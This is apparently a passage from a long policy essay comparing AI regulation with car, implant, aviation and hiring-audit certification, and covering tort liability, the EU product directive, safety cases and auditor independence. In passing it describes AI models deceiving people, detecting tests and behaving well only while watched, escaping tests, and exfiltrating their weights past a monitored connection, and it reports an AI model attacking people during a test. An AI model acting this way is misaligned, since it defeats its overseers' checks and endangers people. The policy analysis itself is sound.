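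According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. French inspectors found the unauthorised gel in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, although it found no evidence of long-term harm such as cancer.

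The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test implants, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A certifier could therefore do what the law normally required and still approve an implant with the wrong contents. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV had been careless. Germany's highest civil court dismissed a patient's claim in 2017, while a French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

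An AI auditor who reads only a developer's safety documents would have the same weakness. Auditors in Illinois will also see internal materials, but a reviewer checking for departures from a framework may still miss a dangerous model.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

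The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing employees whom the agency had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the work. Delegation gives a regulator access to engineers who already know an aircraft that an outside inspector might take years to learn, but those engineers then answer to both the regulator and their employer. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of a US House committee, cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure.

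Regulators' method for keeping catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours depends on someone classifying each failure correctly. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The activation was therefore exempt from the stricter requirements for catastrophic failures, including a ban on relying on a single part. In one of Boeing's own simulator sessions, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and the result was catastrophic. The US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. In 2021, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS.

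Some of the failure was therefore dishonesty, which no certification rule can prevent. But the committee also pointed out that, by the FAA's own account, the plane had complied with the rules. The FAA kept the MAX in service after the first crash, even though it estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It could make that estimate because it now had an accident to learn from. AI regulators who set a limit on the probability of catastrophe would also have difficulty testing the assumptions behind the number before an accident, such as how quickly a human supervisor will notice that an agent has gone wrong.

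### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Supporters hoped the publicity would lead employers to choose fairer tools.

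The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the share of its applicants who advance divided by the share who advance in the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure.

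For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not show that any employer was breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it carries enough weight in the employer's decisions, and the employer judges this for itself. Two firms using identical software could therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

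The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so employers with bad results may have withheld them.

Even a published audit can hide bias. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits and found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once they accounted for missing data. In their example, if another 20 women had applied without stating their sex and none had advanced, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

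Combining data from different jobs can hide far more. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between ratios for single positions and ratios for pooled data. The official example appears to merge figures from several positions and even several employers. An invented case shows how much this can matter:

| Job | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
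|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 40 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 0.4 |
| Nurse | 4 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 44 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 1.0 |

The tool strongly favours one sex for each job, but an auditor who merges the data will report perfect equality.

The city didn't check the paperwork reliably either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent went to the wrong place. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so better procedures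 might have narrowed the difference. Still, two public bodies reached very different conclusions from the same documents, even though a duty to publish a document is about as easy to check as any legal duty.

California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it uses thresholds of computation and revenue, which a company can't easily reinterpret. But like Local Law 144, it sets no maximum for the risks it makes companies disclose.

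### Safer planes and cars

Aviation regulators examine an aircraft's design, manufacture and maintenance and the training of its crew, and they demand extensive paperwork at each stage. Passengers have become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the figure was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times better, even though that period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

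Some of the improvement came from specific rules. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are too close to the ground, and such crashes became much rarer among American airlines. This requirement is a design standard. An inspector can verify that the device is fitted and working, and the device prevents a kind of accident that investigators understood well.

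Car safety has similar successes. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated in 2015 that safety features had saved about 613,000 lives on American roads between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. He compared deaths in similar crashes with and without each feature, which is much better evidence than a fall in total road deaths nationwide.

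The passenger-side study found a gap in what IIHS tested, but crash ratings can predict deaths in the kinds of crash the tests represent. In 2011, IIHS reported that drivers of vehicles rated "good" in its side-impact test were 70 per cent less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated "poor", after adjusting for differences between drivers and vehicles.

### What these industries had

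An airliner's design changes little over decades, so millions of past flights are good evidence of how safe the next flight will be. The Boeing 737 MAX failed in a part that the company had changed. Evidence about an AI model, however, goes out of date within months.

Aviation also has independent accident investigators, who recover flight recorders and publish their findings. The American state laws on frontier AI create no equivalent body. AI investigators would have one large advantage over aviation investigators, because they could rerun the model thousands of times on the same inputs, as researchers did after Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test. This is possible only if the developer has kept the right model and logs.

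Investigations improve safety only if somebody acts on them. The FAA can order every operator of an aircraft type to make a repair. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices. The EU responded more slowly to the PIP scandal. The European Commission recommended surprise inspections in 2013, three years after French inspectors discovered the fraud, and the EU's replacement for the old law took full effect only in 2021. If an AI regulator took eleven years to correct a weak test, the models the test was meant for would be long out of use.

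Engineers in both industries also have a theory of how their products fail. They know how cracks grow in metal and how much force a human chest can withstand, so they can choose tests that cover the main dangers. AI developers have no comparable theory of the behaviour a model learns in training, and random sampling can't make up for that when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

Finally, disasters in these industries were limited enough to learn from. Each crash killed at most a few hundred people, and the rules changed afterwards. Aviation also learns from near misses, through schemes that encourage pilots to report their own mistakes. AI regulators could set up similar schemes for the many failures that do little damage, but the first catastrophic failure might come without an earlier accident to study.

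### How far the comparison goes

Volkswagen, PIP and the MAX are famous because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often certified products are dangerous. Millions of certified cars, implants and flights caused no harm and attracted no attention. The MAX and the safest period in the history of flying both came from the same certification system, so a dramatic failure doesn't show that a system is useless.

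Regulation may have contributed less to these successes than it seems. American road deaths per mile fell by roughly 40 per cent between 1946 and 1966, before the first federal safety standards for cars. Better roads, emergency medicine and laws against drunk driving helped later. Kahane's total includes features that carmakers had fitted before any rule required them. Airlines would have wanted more reliable engines even without a regulator.

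Even careful trials can exaggerate what a rule will achieve. Before American regulators required a third, high-mounted brake light on cars, experiments with taxis and company fleets suggested that it would prevent about half of the relevant rear-end crashes. The government later examined police records and found that the light reduced rear impacts by 4.3 per cent in the long term. One likely reason is that drivers noticed the light more during the trials, when it was unusual, than after every car had one.

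A list like this leaves out failures that nobody measured. A plane crash is obvious, but no individual could have noticed the extra NOx from a Volkswagen, and a rejected applicant can't see how a hiring tool treated everyone else. We know about both problems only because outsiders collected data that the law did not require.

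## How do courts judge technical safety, and can liability secure the outcome?

Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars with instruments on board. A court can't investigate like that. Judges and juries decide from the evidence the parties present, and few could assess a test of an AI model without help.

### Expert evidence

In American courts, each side usually hires its own experts, and the judge decides which of them the jury may hear. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Under *Daubert*, the judge considers whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether any standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

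A machine-checked proof should pass this test easily. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations would probably pass too, because the company has published how far off they were. Probes of a model's internals are less likely to pass. Researchers have mostly measured their error rates on models with planted flaws, so an opposing lawyer could argue that nobody knows how often they fail on ordinary models. State courts may be stricter. Courts in New York and Illinois still mainly ask whether the field generally accepts a new method, and California courts apply a similar test to new scientific techniques. Two courts could therefore admit different evidence in the same dispute and reach different verdicts as a result.

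Finding an expert witness may also be hard. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the AI companies founded and staff many of the leading independent testing groups. Some may still own shares in those companies, and the groups need the companies' permission to test their models. These experts may therefore refuse to testify against a developer on behalf of an injured person.

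A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, but most never have. In the best-known example, from the 1990s, a judge handling thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists. After about two years, they reported that the evidence did not link the implants to the immune diseases that many of the women had. The panel had a large body of published studies to review, but a panel assessing an AI model a few months old would have almost none and would need access to the model itself.

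Judges also rely on government agencies, though less than they used to. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

The decision matters less for technical facts, because courts still review an agency's scientific findings leniently. Congress can also give an agency discretion explicitly. If a federal law required only that AI models be "reasonably safe", judges would ultimately decide what that meant. If it required an agency to set a maximum failure rate, a court would mostly check that the agency had stayed within its powers and explained its choice of rate.

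### The cost of care

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, is the main way American courts have dealt with harm from new technologies. Its most general claim is *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of an accident without the precaution and L is the resulting loss.

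Suppose that, for $2 million a year, a developer could require human approval each time a test agent tries to reach the internet. Without this check, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an escape that does $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million a year, more than the check costs, so a developer that skips the check is negligent. But if the reviewers would stop only one escape in five, the check would prevent just $1 million of expected harm a year, and skipping it would be reasonable.

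P, the chance of an escape, is difficult to estimate. If the developer's expert puts it at 0.1 per cent, the expected harm falls to $500,000 and the developer wins even if the reviewers are perfect. No test described so far could settle which expert is right about a new model. Juries rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted. A jury can do that without estimating P, but another jury may reach a different answer.

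Fifteen years earlier, Hand had also decided that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats sailed into a storm because they had no radio receivers to pick up the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers, but Hand held these owners liable anyway, writing that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain the result by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without one. So OpenAI's reply to California's lawsuit, that every major laboratory faces the same problem, would not be a complete defence to negligence.

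A radio, though, was cheap and known to work. For some AI failures, a plaintiff can point to a similar safeguard, such as a network barrier that would have contained an agent, but nobody sells one that removes an AI system's hidden objectives.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants stricter liability for AI, thinks this defeats negligence claims altogether. He argues that a court cannot find a developer careless if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, who wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. The developers had all said that they took reasonable precautions.

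Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law, but such a claim would be difficult to win. When the precaution is to withhold the model from release, B includes everything its users would have gained from it. That could be many billions of dollars for a popular model, and the plaintiff would have to show that the expected harm was greater.

### What compliance is worth

American courts give more weight to a breach of a recognised standard than to compliance with one, though a developer that has complied will want the court to treat this as proof of care. Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness by itself if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Driving at night without headlights is the usual example. The violation must be connected to the danger. In a New York case from 1926, a man who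 practised medicine without a licence injured a patient, and the appeal court held that the missing licence did not show careless treatment. A developer that published its safety framework late might similarly break SB 53 without having been careless with its model.

Obeying a law or standard usually proves much less. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined how courts have treated standards for earlier technologies in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Columbia Science and Technology Law Review). They searched the legal database Westlaw for published decisions that discuss industry standards, checked the results by hand and kept 107 cases about products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. They concluded that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that non-compliance is rarely enough on its own.

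Their method has weaknesses. The sample leaves out the many disputes that settle, and the article doesn't report how often compliant defendants won. After the researchers had summarised the cases and written outlines, ChatGPT looked for further patterns and drafted two of the article's main parts, which Hurwitz then revised. At least one error remains, in a footnote that merges two of the surveyed cases, one from Pennsylvania and one from New York, and attributes the result to a Michigan court. The main conclusion is still reliable because it agrees with the Restatement, an influential summary of American law that treats compliance with a product-safety regulation as something a jury should consider, but not as a bar to liability.

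The survey also shows that courts' treatment of safety standards and rules varies with the kind of claim and the state. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2023 that, in some cases about defective designs, a manufacturer may not present evidence that it complied with industry standards, because the jury should judge the product and not the maker's conduct. Other courts admit the same evidence and let the jury weigh it. Some judges have excluded a workplace-safety rule from a suit against a manufacturer because the rule was addressed to employers. AI cases could often involve rules addressed to someone other than the defendant, since one company may train a model, a second may build a product on it and a third may put it to use.

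Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will enter court as evidence, not as *safe harbours*. They expect experts to use the standards to explain what a competent company does, or to show that a precaution was feasible. Railway and car standards gained their authority from decades of experience with accidents, but committees are writing AI standards before anyone has comparable experience. Some AI standards, such as ISO 42001, describe how an organisation should manage the risks of AI, so a jury would learn more from a certificate about the company than about its model.

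A case against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system illustrates the prediction. The judge let Tesla cite a standard classification of automated driving, which the company used to argue that the system needed a driver's full attention. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

Legislatures can give compliance more weight. In Texas, a carmaker that meets the relevant federal safety standards is presumed not liable, but the plaintiff can rebut this presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan went further and for years shielded drug manufacturers almost completely once federal regulators had approved a product. Federal law can also block state claims. In 2000, the Supreme Court stopped a suit over a car without an airbag because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between different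 kinds of restraint.

Several states have considered similar provisions for AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a Texas law that gives companies a defence if they comply with a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. Only the Texas Attorney General can enforce the law, so the defence doesn't stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary tort claim. Colorado's original AI Act offered a comparable defence, but a state working group dropped it from a proposed revision. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go furthest, shielding developers from product-liability suits if they test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state a data sheet.

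Fryc gives compliance more weight than Hurwitz and Lu do, writing that following widely adopted standards can be "dispositive" in most strict-liability AI cases. The decisions Fryc quotes don't support this. One calls such standards "highly probative" and another says they are "not conclusive".

A true safe harbour would make a court's task much easier, because the judge would only have to compare the company's records with the standard. It would also prevent a jury from holding a developer liable for following inadequate industry best practice, as Hand held the tug owners liable, so the developer would owe its victims nothing.

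### Causation in an opaque system

A plaintiff who proves carelessness must still prove that it caused the harm. Suppose a developer skips a safety audit and its model later gives somebody fatal advice. If the audit had a 40 per cent chance of catching the flaw, the death would probably have happened anyway, and the family loses on the ordinary standard of proof. Every other family in the same position loses too, so the developer never pays damages for skipping audits, even though audits would have prevented 40 per cent of the deaths.

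Weil considers this a strong reason to abandon negligence for AI, since nobody can examine a model's internals to determine what additional testing would have changed. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell overboard and was not missed until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain refused to search for him, and the court awarded full damages although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. These exceptions help victims, but they also give judges more room to disagree.

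Courts can judge a developer without understanding its model's computations, just as they decide whether drivers were careless without using neuroscience. They can examine the developer's accident rates, policies and decisions to release. Ramakrishnan proposes adding a *malfunction doctrine*, which would let the jury infer negligence without further evidence if a model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong for a human, or clearly violated what people could expect of it. Someone whose relative died after a chatbot encouraged suicide could then get their case to a jury without hiring one of the few experts available.

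The doctrine would help less when a criminal misuses a model. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs of use, which may show that the model helped with an attack. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes the perverse result that the riskier form of release leaves less evidence of causation.

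Foreseeability is likely to be a smaller obstacle. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events. Developers have published so much about models deceiving people and escaping from tests that they would struggle to argue that either was unforeseeable.

### Strict liability and limited assets

Under *strict liability*, a person who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage it causes, however careful they were. Weil argues in the magazine Noema that the law should treat the development of frontier AI the same way. A court would need to establish only that the harm occurred and that the system caused it, which makes this about the easiest outcome-based rule to apply. But the rule applies only after the harm, so neither the developer nor the public can use it to determine on release day whether a model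 is acceptable.

Strict liability can still prevent harm, but only if developers expect to pay for it and can afford to. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is $100 million, so a $50 million precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a firm with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20 million, and it will not spend $50 million to avoid it. The firm would need assets of at least $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Raising the potential harm to a trillion dollars would not change the firm's expected loss.

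Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in this situation, because a firm that takes enough care pays nothing. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose between three safety regimes. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, show the firm's expected loss under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Firm's expected loss | Firm's cost plus loss |
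|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m | $205m |

Under strict liability the firm picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. Under negligence, if a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the firm can spend $50 million and owe nothing more, which is cheaper than $60 million. So negligence improves on strict liability here. Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive regime, but by his own figures it can't, because that regime costs $200 million and the firm expects to lose only $100 million with no safeguards. No liability rule could make the comprehensive regime worth buying for the firm. The $50 million precaution in the earlier example fails for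 the same reason.

He also objects that strict liability can discourage useful releases. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the damage from attacks but collect only a small part of what the defenders gain. A court applying negligence can weigh the defenders' gains against that damage.

Liability can even make a struggling firm more reckless. A developer that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it has little more to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

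### Insurance and punitive damages

One of two remedies Weil proposes for developers' limited assets in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 billion would charge at least $100 million for the risk and much less if the developer removed it, so the developer would pay for the $50 million precaution. A developer that couldn't persuade any insurer to offer an affordable policy could not train or deploy the model, which comes close to requiring proof of safety before release.

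The insurer would need to know that the risk was 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and it could measure this no better than a court can. It would also need $100 billion. An insurer with less could not cover the worst losses, so it would have the same reason to ignore them. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. As Kierans and colleagues describe it, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available. Victims can count on quick payment up to the cap, but the cap does not limit the damage.

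Weil's other remedy is *punitive damages*, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. He would use them to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe whenever a smaller accident reveals that risk. In the example, the firm's limited assets leave $80 million of the expected harm uncovered. Suppose the same flaw has a 2 per cent chance of causing a minor accident, such as an escaped agent that does $10 million of damage. If a court would then award $4 billion in punitive damages ($80 million ÷ 0.02), the firm's total expected liability would rise to about $100 million. The firm would buy the precaution, provided that it also prevented the minor accidents.

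The scheme depends on minor accidents being fairly common. If their probability were 0.2 per cent, the award would have to be $40 billion, twice what the firm owns. Weil accepts that his framework would work badly for dangers that give no warning, and that a firm might learn to suppress small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. To prevent this, he wants the award to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Somebody would have to estimate that correlation for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

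American law also makes such awards difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil concedes that none has based an award on this kind of unrealised risk. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and $4 billion would be 400 times the $10 million in compensation. The Court did uphold a $10 million award in 1993 where the actual damage was only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

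Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that any form of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangers, because doing so creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Punitive damages for near misses would make this worse, because a developer that recorded a small escape might be documenting a $4 billion claim against itself. Aviation's reporting schemes reduce this problem by protecting pilots who come forward.

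Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature could counter this by making developers pay extra damages if they harm someone after failing to investigate the risk or to employ independent evaluators, and by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that even these measures would be enough, and concludes that regulators must be able to check developers' work before harm occurs. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost.

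### Europe's new product rules

The EU has chosen strict liability for defective products, including software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. National governments have until that day to write it into their own law.

A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. To make this easier, Article 9 of the Directive lets a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls this the most significant innovation, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them. The court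 must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They achieve much of what Ramakrishnan wants American judges to achieve through negligence, and they reduce the need for an expert who can explain a model's internals.

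The presumption about safety requirements connects the Directive to the EU's AI Act. If a high-risk system breaks one of the Act's safety requirements, a person it injures may be able to use the breach to establish a defect. A system that meets the requirements can still be defective. The connection will matter little at first, since the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

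Under the Directive, a maker is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence could be important for AI. Suppose a model detected every test, behaved well throughout and then caused a disaster. If no available method could have exposed the flaw, the developer might owe nothing, even though liability under the Directive is meant to apply regardless of fault.

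The Directive also compensates people only for injuries, damage to their private property and lost personal data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent hurts someone, but not if it loses their money. A business such as Hugging Face could not use the Directive to recover the cost of an attack on its servers. The Directive does not require developers to insure themselves either, so it does not solve the problem of limited assets.

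A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault-based rules, but the European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. The attacks by AI agents have revived interest in it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over the idea in late October.

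## What would a statute need in order to narrow the gap?

Under liability rules, the developer decides at release whether a model is safe enough, and a court reviews that decision only if someone gets hurt. Legislators who want an earlier check can choose from several proposals. Some make compliance easier for a court to verify, some make a compliant model more likely to be safe, and a few do both for a limited range of harms.

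### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their frameworks.

In a safety case, the *claim* is what the developer wants to establish, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the *evidence* to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model could not copy itself out of the company's computers unnoticed. The developer argues that the model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, that the only outside connection lets through no more than one gigabyte an hour, and that staff review the traffic every day. At most 24 gigabytes, or 2.4 per cent of the model, could leave before somebody looked. The evidence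 would be the size of the files, a proof about the program that limits the traffic, and the staff's records. Writing out the argument also reveals that the developer hasn't shown that staff would recognise the stolen data.

Feakins and colleagues find that some published work on AI lacks an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. One example offers evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supports that claim. They also complain that developers' safety cases tend to justify a release by not having found problems. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only one step in the argument for their safety.

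The American state laws allow a developer to release a model without anyone's approval, and the Attorney General has to prove any violation. A statute could reverse this burden by barring release until a regulator accepts the developer's safety case. The developer would then be unable to release a model if the evidence didn't show whether it was safe. American drug companies have needed regulatory approval before selling a new medicine since 1962.

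A court could review a regulator's decision on a safety case without deciding whether the model is safe. American courts already review regulators' decisions by asking whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its conclusion. In 1983, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule that required either airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted the seat belts but had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court sent the question back to the agency without deciding which device was better. With a safety case, a court could ask whether the evidence concerns the right version of the system, whether the argument connects that evidence to the claim, and whether the regulator answered any contrary evidence. Judges would probably agree on these questions more often than on whether a model is safe.

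They should not judge each step in isolation, though. If an argument depends on ten independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely to be true, well above the civil standard, the probability that all ten are true is only about 11 per cent. Even at 95 per cent each, it is about 60 per cent.

Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because engineers are supposed to revise a safety case throughout a system's life. But a court needs to know which version applied. A statute could require developers to date each version and get the regulator's approval for any change that removes a safeguard. This would close the loophole in Illinois, where a developer can rewrite its framework just before a release. The regulator would need enough good engineers to read long documents and notice when a step is missing.

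### A public limit on residual risk

Somebody has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. The EU AI Act leaves that decision to the provider, while Levy and Perl want a public authority to make it. Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, did this for nuclear power after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, when it published limits on the risk to people living near a plant. It considers an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 intolerable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

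An AI regulator couldn't copy these numbers directly, because they limit the risk to people living near a single plant. An AI system that gave everyone on Earth a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year would kill about 800,000 people a year on average. The regulator would also have to account for the number of systems in use. If society accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year and 20 equally risky systems are in use, each can have an annual risk of only about one in 200,000.

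The legislature has the best claim to choose the number, because the choice determines how much danger people must accept for other people's benefit. But legislatures amend statutes slowly, so a workable compromise is for the statute to set a ceiling and let an agency set lower limits for particular kinds of system. After *Loper Bright*, an American statute should grant this power explicitly.

A published limit defines "safe" as a specific level of risk that a court can look up. The court still can't measure whether a new model meets a limit of one in 200,000. The limit is most useful when a regulator adds up the risks in a safety case, compares the total with the limit, and checks how much of that total rests on guesses.

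### Auditors whom the developer does not choose

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, certain heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by a private firm. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, often less than it cost to take the measurements.

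About half of the 473 plants in the trial kept this system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
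- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes made this 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better firms. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, so the reform improved both the evidence and the outcome. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

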